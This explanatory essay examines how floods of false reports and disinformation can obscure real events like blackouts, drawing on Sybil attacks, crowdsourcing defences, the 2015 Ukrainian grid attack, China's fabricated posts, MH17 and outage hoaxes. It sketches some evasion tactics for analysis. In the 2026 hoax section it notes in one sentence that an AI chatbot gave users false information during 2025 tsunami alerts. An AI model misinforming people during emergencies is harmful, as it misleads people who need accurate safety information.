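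But no one can discount the thousand accounts without first finding out that they belong to one person. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave this problem its name. In a Sybil attack, one participant forges many identities in a system that relies on those identities being separate. Douceur was writing about networks in which computers guard against loss by storing copies of a file on several unfamiliar machines. If those are all really one machine, the copies offer no protection. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) extends the idea to sensor networks, where an attacker can inject false measurements to hide the true state of what the sensors measure. Systems that decide by majority vote are especially vulnerable.

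Douceur proved that a system without a central authority can almost never rule out such an attack. Such a system can check that two identities are distinct only by setting them a task that one participant could not manage alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. An attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants. If the tests happen at different times, even a weak attacker can pass as any number by reusing the same machine. Asking accepted identities to vouch for new ones does not help much, since forged identities can vouch for each other. If a system works only while no more than a third of its identities are hostile, and each attacker can present 100 identities, then one attacker among 201 participants controls 100 of the 300 identities, exactly a third. The system fails if more than one in 201 participants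 is an attacker.

An authority that gave each participant exactly one identity would solve the problem completely. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found this to be the most commonly cited solution, but noted that Douceur offered no way to ensure that nobody gets two. Attackers can also obtain valid certificates. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026), a study of connected cars, assumes an attacker who already has them. In one attack it models, the attacker fills a road with imaginary vehicles to simulate a traffic jam around their own car or another one.

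An electricity company has a list of the addresses it supplies, so it could accept one report from each customer account. A social media site has no such list, but it might use evidence that an account's owner has been physically present somewhere. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) tested this idea for Waze, a navigation app that relies on reports from drivers' phones. Its method links devices that have been physically close to each other, then looks for groups with few links to trusted users.

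In the experiment, an attacker tried to hide 1,000 fake devices. When only one of them had links to real users, the method almost always ranked the fakes as more suspicious than real devices, even if the attacker made 50,000 links. To make the ranking no better than chance, the attacker needed at least 500 fakes with such links, each expensive to maintain. Physical presence is hard to fake in bulk, so a similar test might expose most of the thousand supposed residents, though it would work badly for a real visitor who had arrived that morning.

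### Finding the honest reports

Even if nobody can link the accounts, the pattern of their answers may show which ones to believe. Researchers have studied this mainly in crowdsourcing, where many paid or volunteer workers label the same items, such as photographs.

Simple voting does poorly against false reports. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) mixed up to 40 saboteurs with 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts. Methods that estimated each worker's reliability stayed accurate until about 35% of the workers were saboteurs, though their results became more erratic. A vote weighted by apparent reliability became less accurate than a plain majority vote at around 30%. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) varied how closely 20 saboteurs in a crowd of 80 coordinated their answers, and found that closer coordination did more damage. In the invented country, 95%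 of the spikes are fake and one person controls all the fake ones, which is far worse than the conditions in either experiment.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that can in theory tolerate a hostile majority, provided that the honest workers make independent errors and number more than K², where K is the number of possible answers. A question with two answers, "dark" or "lit", would need more than four honest workers.

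*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) makes fewer assumptions about the hostile workers, who may collude and know exactly how the honest ones behave. The honest workers give roughly similar answers, so they form a group. If that group makes up 5% of the crowd, there can be at most 20 separate groups of that size. The manager then checks a few items personally and keeps the group whose answers match the manager's own.

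These personal checks are essential when honest workers are in the minority. Liars could copy the honest group's behaviour exactly but shuffle the items, producing a false group as consistent as the true one. No analysis of the answers alone could tell the two groups apart. But only a few checks are needed, and their number does not grow with the size of the crowd.

The proof depends on the manager assigning each worker a random selection of items, but a witness to a blackout can usually report on only one street. In the bound that Steinhardt and colleagues proved, the number of ratings needed from each worker also grows a thousandfold when the share of honest workers falls from 50% to 5%.

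But a few checks can still cast doubt on many false reports when the accounts leave other traces of who controls them. If one linked network of accounts produced all 190 fabricated spikes, finding the lights on in one of those districts would give the team reason to doubt the other 189. If the liar had split the work among ten separate networks, the team would waste at most ten checks on them. With the ten real outages, that makes 20 checks, which the team could finish in one hour instead of ten. However, the team may mistake real neighbours for a network, because they all start posting about the same thing at the same minute.

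### Faster checks, false meters and silent districts

So far the team has checked districts by hand, but a utility with smart meters can ping many at the same time. At 2,000 checks an hour instead of 20, it would find the last of the ten dark districts after about five and a half minutes. It could also ignore the posts and test all 500 districts. One round of checks would flag about 9.5 dark districts and 4.9 lit ones, few enough to investigate individually. False reports would therefore delay an operator with good meters by minutes at most. People outside the company cannot ping its meters. For them, a spike in posts still means a 5% chance that the district is dark, until the utility publishes its results and they decide to believe it, or they find their own measurement.

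Suppose an intruder has falsified the telemetry so that the meters in 38 of the 190 lit districts always report an outage. A "dark" result then raises the chance of a real blackout in a district from 5% to only 19%. Pinging the same meters again leaves it at 19%, because the falsified ones repeat the same answer. Balayla similarly warns that repeating a medical test under the same conditions may not provide independent evidence, and recommends a different test where one exists. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* also explains that dependence between tests affects how well the whole sequence performs. If a telephone call to someone in the district were as accurate as a meter that hasn't been tampered with, a call confirming the outage would raise the chance from 19% to 96%.

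An intruder could do more harm by making the meters in districts without power look normal, because the team would then rule out the places it was trying to find. This combination of false reports and false meter readings comes closest to hiding a real blackout, but it requires a break-in at the utility as well as a flood of posts, and a check that doesn't use the meters would still reveal the outage.

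Some dark districts may also produce no spike in reports because few residents can get online. Suppose only 4 of the 10 dark districts produce a spike. The 194 districts with spikes then contain 4 dark ones, or 2.1%, while the 306 without spikes contain 6, or 2.0%, so the spikes are almost useless for deciding where to look. A team that checked only districts with spikes would need about two hours on average to find its first dark one, and would never find the other six. To find all ten, it would have to put all 500 districts in the queue, and it would find the last after nearly 23 hours. This damages the search more than hundreds of extra fakes would. The team could recover some of the loss by treating an unusual absence of posts as a reason to check a district, since residents with working internet connections rarely all stop posting.

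Finally, the formulas assume that the team keeps checking reports, but people who find only false alarms may stop. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing (2001) described police officers in Salt Lake City, where more than 99% of alarm calls were false, as increasingly complacent. Phil Schaenman, who had written a report on the problem, told the Associated Press (2014), "If they cry wolf 98 percent of the time, it's not taken seriously." A team that gave up after an hour of finding only false reports would miss the hypothetical blackout about a third of the time, even if every check it made was correct.

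Some police forces have responded by requiring evidence before they send anyone. Since October 2024, the City of Seattle has sent officers to a monitored alarm only if it is supported by video, audio, an eyewitness or similar evidence. Salt Lake City introduced a similar rule in December 2000. The Salt Lake City Police Department's *verified response summary* shows that officers responded to 9,439 alarms in 2000 and only 898 in 2001. The number of valid alarms among them fell from 64 to 5, so the proportion of valid ones hardly changed. The rule saved a great deal of police time, but it doesn't seem to have made the remaining alarms more trustworthy. A similar rule for outage reports would protect repair crews from large numbers of false reports, but it would also exclude any blacked-out district whose residents could not send the required evidence.

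## Has noise been used to obscure real events before?

People have used noise to obscure real events before. In December 2015, attackers who had just cut off the power in parts of Ukraine jammed a power company's phone lines with automated calls. In 2013 and 2014, officials in a Chinese district posted bursts of patriotic messages, some of them right after riots or an explosion. After flight MH17 came down over Ukraine in July 2014, Russian media offered several explanations that could not all be true. Only the attack on the power companies caused a blackout, but the other two cases show how noise can affect people who cannot see an event for themselves.

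### Ukraine's power companies, 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at power companies in Ukraine watched the cursors on their screens move by themselves. Intruders had taken over the workstations remotely and were switching off substations. They attacked three regional distributors within 30 minutes of each other and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an official American account based on interviews with company staff.

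Specialists from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reconstructed the attack in E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC is the centre through which North American electricity companies share security information. The intruders appear to have had access for more than six months, which gave them time to learn how each company ran its network. On the day of the attack, they locked operators out of their workstations, cut the power, and disabled the equipment that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations. They also erased computers, which made restoring the power harder. Meanwhile, they made thousands of calls to at least one company's call centre so that customers could not get through.

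In *Attacks on Ukrainian Power Providers Hold Lessons for the Future* (Lemos, 2016), Robert M. Lee, one of the SANS specialists, explained why the calls mattered. He said a grid operator can learn that the power is out from its control system or from customers who call. The companies had lost their control systems and had to rely on customers' calls, but the attackers interfered with those the same afternoon.

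Even so, the fake calls did not hide the blackout. They blocked messages coming into the companies, but the companies could still make announcements. The operators had watched the blackout happen, and two of the companies soon told the public. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the distributor in Ivano-Frankivsk asked customers that day not to phone in outages, so that its staff could deal with the crisis. Its technical director said that "outsiders" had tampered with the control systems. The distributor for the Kyiv region published how many substations and customers it had lost and admitted to trouble with its call line, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. The next day, a Ukrainian news outlet reported that hackers had cut off half of the Ivano-Frankivsk region.

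The extent of the blackout was harder to establish. According to Sobczak and Behr, the attackers cut the backup power to one control centre at six in the evening, and its staff could no longer see what was happening on their network. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) adds that the Kyiv company could not receive calls about where the outages were. Outsiders also underestimated the blackout at first, even without false reports to mislead them. They put it at about 80,000 customers, when the total was nearly three times that, because the Kyiv company had published its own figure before anyone realised that the attackers had hit two other companies.

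Experts disagree about what the calls were for. E-ISAC noted that the calls had first seemed meant to stop customers from telling operators how far the outage reached. After reviewing all the evidence, the SANS specialists thought the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers, who could not reach anyone to find out what was going on. Lee was one of the report's three authors, so he seems to have changed his mind in the two months after he spoke to Lemos. If the later view is right, the calls mainly kept customers from learning the cause and likely duration of the outage.

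It is also hard to tell whether the calls slowed the repairs. Idaho National Laboratory concluded that they hurt the response, since a company without working screens also could not hear from its customers, but it gave no figure for the delay. Even if every phone had worked, engineers would have had to drive to the substations and switch the power back on by hand, because the intruders had disabled the remote controls. According to SANS, all service returned within three to six hours. The Kyiv company's call centre was down for three hours, yet the company had all its customers back by 18:56, a little under three and a half hours after the attack began and near the fast end of that range. The three companies differed in too many ways for this to prove the calls harmless, but nothing in the restoration times suggests a long delay.

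The calls may have mattered so little because the attack shut off whole substations. A crew that reached a substation could see the open switches and close them without knowing which customers had complained. The same flood of calls might do more harm after a storm, when a company needs customers to report hundreds of small faults scattered over a local network.

The cause took longest to settle. Officials at the companies concluded within hours that they had been attacked. The SANS specialists were privately sceptical at first, because companies with ordinary reliability problems often blame malware that happens to be on their networks. They had reason for caution. Booz Allen Hamilton's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016) describes how early reports blamed hackers for 2007 blackouts in Brazil that further investigation attributed to poor maintenance. The American government confirmed the attack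 in Ukraine on 25 February 2016, two months after it happened. Ukraine's security service had blamed Russia immediately, but CISA added an official American attribution to its account only in July 2021.

The calls had little to do with that delay. Investigators needed time to interview staff and examine damaged computers, some of which the attackers had wiped. The people restoring power did not need to know who the attackers were. They recognized the outage almost immediately and knew enough about its cause to switch to manual operation the same afternoon.

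The calls tied up the lines, so real customers got no answer. None of the accounts describes callers inventing outages in places that still had power. The effect was closer to blocking real reports than to hiding them among false ones, and the company could tell at once that something was wrong with its phones. A few hundred believable calls from invented addresses might have been more confusing.

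### China's fabricated posts

China's government has run a far larger operation for years. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied it in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, using emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in December 2014. The emails covered two years and came from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province. Local officials had sent the office copies of their social media posts to claim credit for writing them. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 of these posts, which came from more than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court.

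The Chinese public calls such writers the "50c party", after a rumour that they earn fifty cents per post. King and colleagues found no evidence of per-post payment. They also looked for bots and found none, so government employees apparently wrote all these messages while posing as ordinary people.

Most journalists and scholars, including the three researchers, had believed that these writers argued with the government's critics. The researchers tested this by sorting a random sample of 200 posts by hand. None argued about a controversial subject or taunted a foreign country. If 5% of all the posts had done either, the chance of finding none would have been 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. In a statistical analysis of the whole archive, the researchers classed about 80% of the posts as cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to dead heroes, and another 14% as praise or suggestions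 on matters that nobody disputes.

Officials might have argued online without sending those posts to the office. To check, the researchers downloaded 167,977 posts from 498 accounts that the leak had exposed on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. Cheerleading made up 51% of these posts, a smaller share than among those sent to the office. Argument made up a larger share than before, but still only 6%.

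The posts came in bursts. One followed riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, in the summer of 2013. At 5:30 one afternoon, the Zhanggong office sent an email pointing out three popular posts about the violence. By 8:00 that evening, it had told the city government that it had produced hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi's "China Dream". Another burst, of about 3,500 posts, followed a railway explosion in Urumqi in May 2014. The largest, of more than 18,000, came around the festival when families tend their relatives' graves, which has often been an occasion for protest. The emails contained instructions for writers to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events".

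King and colleagues concluded that the government aimed to draw attention away from events that might bring people onto the streets. They acknowledged that they could not know the reason for any particular burst. Some bursts coincided with political meetings that officials might have wanted to celebrate anyway. The emails about Shanshan are better evidence of distraction, because they show that the office noticed the riots and then put out posts about something else within two and a half hours.

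If that was the aim, the posts were meant to obscure the riots, or at least their importance, from people who were not there. A resident of Shanshan would hardly forget a riot because strangers in Jiangxi were praising economic growth, but a reader in another province might never scroll far enough to learn of it. Witnesses cannot refute this method, because it does not require lies about the event.

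King and colleagues estimated that there were about 448 million such posts a year, or roughly 1.2 million a day, by extrapolating from Zhanggong to the rest of China. They warned that the district's revolutionary history might make it unusual, but they found similar content in other counties. The similarity supports their finding about what the posts contain more directly than it supports the total number.

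A state-owned newspaper responded to an early version of the study with an editorial, which the researchers took as a rare admission that the operation exists and as confirmation of their results. But neither the editorial nor the leaked emails show whether the posts work. The emails record what officials wrote, not what readers did next. King and colleagues argued that posts concentrated in bursts should be more effective than the same number spread through the year. That is plausible, since heavy posting on one day takes up more of what a reader sees, but it doesn't show how many people missed the news.

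The study showed that people are bad at recognising this kind of noise. The researchers examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party. About 65% of these posts taunted foreign countries or argued, and only 5% were cheerleading, almost the reverse of what the real government writers produced. Most of the accusers had probably picked the wrong people. Someone filtering outage reports by instinct could similarly discard an angry resident's true account and keep a calm, pleasant fake.

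### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 came down in eastern Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces were fighting pro-Russian separatists. All 298 people on board died. Nobody could deny the crash, so the dispute was about its cause. Russian media offered rival explanations, which Christopher Paul cited as an example of the "firehose of falsehood". According to Malaysiakini, one popular version on Russian state television was that Ukrainian forces had tried to shoot down President Putin's plane and hit the airliner by mistake.

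Two weeks after the crash, the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, published a survey of 1,501 people in Russia's six largest cities. RFE/RL's *Majority In Russia Believe Malaysian Jet Shot Down By Ukrainians* reports that 46% said a Ukrainian missile fired from the ground had destroyed the plane, 36% said a Ukrainian warplane had, and 3% said the separatists had. Malaysiakini and others added the first two figures and reported that 82% blamed Ukraine's military. But The Week's *A surprising number of Russians think Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight* notes that people could choose more than one answer. Anyone who chose both would be counted twice in that total, so the true share lay between 46% and 82%.

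The international investigators reached a very different conclusion, which even the Russian state news agency TASS reported. According to its article *Half Russians believe MH17 was downed by Ukrainian military*, they concluded that the missile came from territory the separatist militia controlled, and from a launcher brought from Russia. American and European officials had already blamed the separatists in the first two weeks after the crash, despite the competing explanations.

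Polls found that Russians widely blamed Ukraine for the downing of Flight MH17, though the polls used different questions and samples, so their results cannot be joined into a single trend. In August 2014, 50% of respondents said the Ukrainian government bore the greatest responsibility for the deaths, according to the Levada Center's *Who downed the Malaysian Boeing in eastern Ukraine?*. A year after the crash, *Most Russians Support Tribunal for MH17* (Tyan, 2015) reported that 85% blamed Ukraine. Most respondents in that survey also supported an international tribunal, perhaps because they expected it to convict Ukrainians.

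In October 2016 the state-run pollster VTsIOM again asked Russians who was to blame for the MH17 crash. Half blamed Ukraine, 14% Western special forces and 7% terrorists with no link to the war, while only 4% blamed the separatists and 1% Russia (The Moscow Times, *Half of Russians Blame Ukraine for MH17 Crash*, 2016). TASS reports that 64% in the same survey said they knew what the international investigators had concluded.

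Ignorance alone cannot explain these figures. Assuming that each person gave one answer about who was responsible, 71% chose an explanation that the investigators' conclusion contradicts. If 64% knew of the conclusion, then at least 64 + 71 − 100 = 35% of the respondents knew of it and still chose a different explanation. Some of them may have claimed to know more than they did, as people do in surveys, but many Russians had heard the independent investigators' conclusion and still did not accept it.

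Someone who thinks the investigators would have blamed Russia whatever they found will give their conclusion a likelihood ratio of 1, and more reports from the same investigators will not help. Many Russians had reason to think so before the plane took off. In a survey from April to June 2014, Gallup found that fewer than 10% of Russians considered Western media a credible source. A Levada sociologist attributed opinion about the crash largely to state television, the main source of news about Ukraine for more than 90% of Russians.

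In the 2016 survey, 64% of people aged 60 or over blamed the Ukrainian army, compared with 28% of those aged 18 to 24. This gap would fit the sociologist's explanation if younger Russians watched less state television, though the two age groups also differ in other ways.

By 2020, 10% of Russians held their own country responsible for shooting down MH17, up from 2% in 2015, according to a joint survey by Levada and Leiden University reported in The Moscow Times (2020), *Share of Russians Who Believe Their Country Shot Down MH17 Rises Five-Fold*. In the same survey, 60% still blamed Ukraine and 26% found the question hard to answer.

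These answers only partly fit the idea that contradictory stories leave people believing nothing. About a quarter of Russians had no view more than five years after the crash, perhaps because they had heard too many explanations. But more than twice as many had settled on a culprit. The story that a missile from the ground hit the plane contradicts the story that a warplane fired it, but both have the same culprit, so a viewer could forget the details and still believe the conclusion. The polls can't separate the effect of the contradictions from the effect of hearing for years, on nearly every channel, that Russia was innocent. They also covered only Russians, so they don't show how many people abroad were persuaded or confused by the same stories.

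### Three kinds of noise

The three cases differ in almost everything that matters for a blackout.

| | Form of the noise | Fact it may have obscured | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ukraine's power companies** | Automated calls | Extent | Operators | About three hours |
| | | Cause and duration | Customers | About three hours |
| **China's fabricated posts** | Praise for other things | Occurrence | Readers far from the event | Unknown |
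| **Flight MH17** | Rival explanations | Cause | The Russian public | More than five years |

Noise lasted longest when the audience could not check a fact personally and distrusted those who had. Russian television viewers could not inspect the crash site, but customers in Ivano-Frankivsk could tell for themselves when their power went off and came back. A false story about why a blackout happened might therefore survive for years after the power returns, particularly if a government repeats it. That would matter a great deal for deciding whom to punish, but less for repairs, because engineers can find a failed transformer by inspecting the equipment.

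The people behind the noise also had different resources from the liar in the invented province. China's government could assign the work to its own employees, Russia's could rely on television channels it controlled, and the attackers in Ukraine had months of access to the companies' networks. None of them depended on false reports alone, so the cases are weak evidence of how far a person with only a large number of accounts would get. These cases also differ from the invented disasters other people have spread, which had no real event behind them, and from the rumours in real blackouts, which arose without a plan.

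### The concealments that nobody knows about

The record of past cases has a more serious weakness. If somebody had hidden a blackout completely, nobody could include it in a list of hidden blackouts. Suppose that a fraction s of all attempts succeed, and that only the failures ever become known. Then:

known attempts = all attempts × (1 − s)

Three known failures could equally mean three attempts that all failed or 30 attempts of which 27 succeeded. The record would contain only failures in either case, so we can't estimate the success rate, s, from the record alone.

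E-ISAC calls the Ukrainian attacks the first "publicly acknowledged" incidents of their kind to cause power outages, which leaves open the possibility that earlier ones went undisclosed. It also notes that the Ukrainian companies and government shared more about the attacks than anyone had before about a confirmed attack of this sort. A more secretive company might have blamed a technical fault, and its customers would have had no easy way to check.

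China's operation shows the problem is real. Before the leak, researchers had looked for signs of the operation with sophisticated statistical methods, and one team cited by King and colleagues found "no evidence of large-scale" activity by the 50c party on Weibo. Yet officials in Zhanggong had been posting there throughout 2013 and 2014. If the blogger had not released the emails, the best available study would have suggested there was little such activity on Weibo.

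The record also leaves out attempts that people ignored. If someone posts a thousand false reports during an outage and nobody pays attention, journalists and security companies have little reason to write about it. Known cases therefore tend to be those in which the false reports attracted notice but didn't prevent discovery, and the average attempt could be more or less effective than these.

Hiding an event completely and permanently is hard, though, especially a blackout. Many concealments that work for a while will fail later, when a resident returns home, an employee talks or an insurer asks for records, and these would be recorded as long delays. If false reports could regularly hide large blackouts for weeks, some of those blackouts should have come to light by now. The Ukrainian blackout was public within hours, which is some evidence against the strong claim, but it is only one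 case, and the attackers may never have intended to hide it.

Researchers could look for missing cases by comparing news reports with same-day measurements that do not depend on witnesses, such as satellite images and internet connectivity data. A district that went dark or offline without any report of an outage would deserve investigation. Internet routing data has already revealed one unreported power failure, at a data centre after the Iberian blackout. This method would be better at finding long outages than short ones. The Ukrainian blackout began in the afternoon and lasted up to six hours, so most of the lights were back on before a satellite passing after midnight could have recorded the outage.

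## What happened when invented emergencies were spread?

In the invented province, the one true blackout report appears among false reports about forty other cities. People have often spread similar reports of emergencies that never happened, and these hoaxes give some idea of how long a fabricated report lasts once somebody checks it. Hoaxes may also do harm later if people who remember a false alarm ignore a true one. Researchers have studied that possibility mainly with tornado warnings.

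### A chemical plant in Louisiana

At about 8:30 on the morning of 11 September 2014, a resident of St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, called Duval Arthur, the local director of emergency preparedness, about a text message. It warned of toxic fumes until 1:30 p.m. and told people to take shelter and check the local media. Two more residents called about the same message. Adrian Chen described that morning in *The Agency* (2015), an investigation for the New York Times Magazine that the fact-checking site StopFake republished.

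The hoaxers fabricated plenty of evidence. Dozens of fake Twitter accounts posted hundreds of messages about an explosion at Columbian Chemicals, a plant that made carbon black for rubber and plastics. They shared pictures of flames, a video supposedly from a petrol station's security camera, and a fake screenshot of CNN's home page. A YouTube video appeared to show the Islamic State claiming responsibility, and somebody wrote a Wikipedia page that cited it. The hoaxers also built working copies of the websites of Louisiana newspapers and television stations. A resident who followed the advice to check local media could have landed on one of these copies and found the explosion confirmed.

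The copied websites seemed to confirm the report independently, but they did not fool Arthur because he chose his own ways to check it. He asked his staff whether any of them had sent the alert, then called the plant, which reported no problems. About two hours after the first text message, the company announced that there had been no explosion. A few calls were enough because the hoaxers had named a single plant with a working telephone. Checking would have taken him much longer if they had named forty plants in forty towns.

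Chen linked the hoax to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that paid hundreds of Russians to post pro-Kremlin comments under false names. Most of the fake accounts had posted through a tool hosted on a website registered by a Mikhail Burchik, and leaked documents listed a Mikhail Burchik as the agency's executive director. When Chen called him, Burchik denied working there and suggested that the director was another man with the same name. But the email address in the leak matched the one on his website. Chen also thought he recognised the narrator of a hoax video in an animation by a group that posted photographs from the agency's building.

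The evidence that the company ran the hoax is circumstantial, and none of the employees Chen met knew of a department that had done it. In WUTC's *Russian Trolls Spread False Information On The Internet* (2015), the presenter Audie Cornish said only that such hoaxes "appear to be" the company's work. Many of the same accounts spread news of an invented Ebola outbreak in Atlanta three months later, again with videos made for the purpose, so Arthur's explanation, a tasteless prank on the anniversary of the September 11 attacks, seems unlikely. Nobody has established what the hoaxers hoped to achieve.

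### #DCblackout

On 1 June 2020, after a night of protests in Washington over the police killing of George Floyd, posts on Twitter claimed that the authorities had cut the city's phone and internet connections so that nobody could report what the police did next. They also claimed that protesters had disappeared. The connections had never failed. The hashtag #dcblackout appeared in around 500,000 tweets in its first nine hours, according to Engler (2020) in *How Platforms Can Prevent Misinformation Like #dcblackout*, and was approaching a million mentions by that afternoon, according to Austermuhle and Parks in *‘None Of This Is True’*.

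The BBC's misinformation specialists traced the rumour to a Facebook group called Trump 2020. Half an hour later it reached Twitter through an obscure account, which had five followers when Snopes examined it for *Did the Internet Go Dark in D.C. During White House Protests?* (2020). Many of the accounts that then spread the rumour also had almost no followers, and some had been created that morning. They reached an audience by adding #dcprotests, the hashtag that residents used to follow the demonstrations. Anyone who woke up and searched for news of the night found the rumour before journalists had contradicted it.

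An ordinary overnight lull in posts may also have made the rumour more believable. A CBS reporter pointed out that even television crews need to sleep. When witnesses go home at three in the morning, they stop posting, and a reader in another state can't easily tell whether they are asleep or cut off. Snopes found no sign that the accounts attracting the most attention were in the Washington area.

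Reporters who had been on the streets soon said that their phones had worked, and NetBlocks, which monitors internet disruptions, found no sign of a large one. Telephone companies also confirmed that there had been no blackout, according to *Misinformation in the Fog of Tear Gas* (Nimmo and Eib, 2020). But these corrections reached far fewer people than the rumour had.

About twelve hours after the rumour began, hundreds of accounts, some of them hacked from real people, started posting an identical denial. Its supposed author, a resident of the Washington area, said the hashtag looked like misinformation. The denial was correct, but readers quickly noticed that the posts were copies, and many concluded that if bots were calling the blackout a hoax, there must be some truth to it. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, called this a "double negative".

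Bayes' theorem shows how a true denial can make a rumour more believable. Suppose a reader gives the rumour a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees several hundred copies of one denial, which she thinks are five times as likely to appear if the government is hiding something as if nothing happened. Her odds rise to 5 to 4, or a 56% chance.

Her arithmetic is right, but she has overlooked that the copies may have come from whoever was spreading the rumour, or from someone else who wanted to cause confusion. That person might post them whether or not the phones had failed. If so, the copies have a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should keep her estimate at 20%, then lower it a lot once she sees the NetBlocks measurements.

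Someone could reverse this tactic to hide a real blackout by posting hundreds of identical, badly written reports of it. Readers who noticed the copying might dismiss the blackout as a hoax, along with residents' own posts about it, so clumsy reports would work better than convincing ones.

Nobody has established who organised the #DCblackout campaign, or whether one group was behind all of it. Twitter suspended hundreds of accounts for coordinated spam, but Engler noted that identifying who ran them would require Twitter's data or an investigation by the company. He was not certain that the original posts were fake, so a few frightened people may have started a rumour that somebody else amplified. Linvill called the use of competing stories "a classic Russian move" but hesitated to blame anyone in particular. The bot researcher Darius Kazemi suspected that the same operation had spread both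 the rumour and the denial, but he was still investigating at the time.

It is also unclear how many people believed the rumour. Linvill said that if a million people posted about it and only 20% believed it, that would still be 200,000 people. But the 20% was only an illustration, and the million was a count of mentions, which came from fewer than a million people. Many of the posts were warnings that the story was false.

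### The outage hoaxes of 2026

Several hoaxes in 2026 predicted a blackout instead of reporting one. Predictions are harder to disprove because people can't check them by seeing whether their lights work.

In November, British social media users shared what looked like an announcement from National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales. It warned that large parts of the country would lose power from 4 p.m. on Thursday 19 November because of a "critical fault", although faults can't be scheduled days in advance. National Grid publicly denied the story on 16 November, and Full Fact's *Fake National Grid warning about ‘major blackout’ shared online* (2026) followed a day later. No nationwide blackout occurred on the 19th. The Journal suggested that two genuine items may have fed the rumour: an October campaign encouraging households to prepare for emergencies and a BBC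 article about plans for a nationwide blackout.

American users shared warnings of a 90-day blackout starting on 17 November, the date of a routine test of the national emergency alert system. In one video, President Trump appeared to announce it. The fact-checker PolitiFact found that the video was altered footage of him speaking on 9 November, and that the account behind it was urging people to buy cryptocurrency before the blackout, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Another post claimed that the blackout had already begun, citing as proof a real Microsoft outage and a real order that had briefly grounded flights. Grok had given users false information during the Pacific tsunami alerts of 2025, but this time it correctly said that no blackout was planned, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test*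 (2026).

Two other hoaxes led people to spend money. In Metro Cebu, in the Philippines, posts predicted six months of rotating power cuts. Some residents reportedly spent more than 10,000 pesos each on generators, solar panels and power banks, according to SunStar's *False alarms and panic buying*. The local electricity companies said supplies were stable and suspected that some of the posts came from people selling such equipment. In China, the BBC reported in July that videos with false claims about power cuts had set off panic buying during a season of storms and floods. *Valul de conținut fals creat cu IA ia amploare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian summary of the BBC's report, adds that people rushed to buy water and food.

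Press coverage linked most of these hoaxes to AI, but the evidence varies. The most specific evidence comes from the Chinese police, who published 15 cases of disaster rumours in August. They said a man in Shenzhen had used AI to doctor official typhoon notices and somebody in Qingyuan had used it to fake notices of school and business closures, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026). These are police accusations in a state-run newspaper, and none of the notices concerned a power cut.

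AI use in the outage hoaxes is mostly an assumption. Outlook India's *How AI Deepfakes Are Complicating Disaster Response In China* mentions the outage videos in an article about deepfakes but doesn't show that AI produced them. SunStar blamed AI in its headline for the panic in Cebu, but the article gives no evidence that anyone used it to write the posts. PolitiFact called the Trump video manipulated, which could mean AI or ordinary editing. National Grid called the British notice false without mentioning AI, and anyone with an image editor could have made it.

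### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

These hoaxes ended with companies or officials telling people to ignore a warning, and the people who ignored it were right to do so. They might also ignore the next warning, even if it is true.

Tornado warnings are a good test of this because so many are wrong. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By that definition, 74% of tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, people should respond less in places that have had more false alarms.

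Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in deaths and injuries. They compared parts of the United States with different proportions of false alarms, using casualty records that began in 1986. Where the recent proportion was higher, tornadoes killed and injured more people. Trainor and colleagues summarise their work as showing that a high proportion of false alarms raised the likelihood of casualties by 29% to 40%. But casualty records do not show who heard a warning or how they responded. Places with many false alarms might also have weaker houses or more tornadoes at night, and a statistical model can only partly correct for such differences.

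Trainor and colleagues therefore telephoned households after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and asked what people had done. They completed 804 interviews. People were less likely to have taken any protective action in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false over the previous three years. If half the households took action in a county where 50% of warnings were false, the researchers' model implies that about 35% would do so in an otherwise similar county where 80% were false.

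Their other results make it harder to explain why. About 65% of the people interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), though in most of these areas more than half the warnings were false. These ratings did not predict whether people took action. If people barely notice false alarms, it is unclear why false alarms would lead them to ignore warnings. People may get into the habit of ignoring warnings without counting the false ones, or the counties may differ in some way that the researchers did not measure. Only 11% of the households that the researchers tried to reach took part, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

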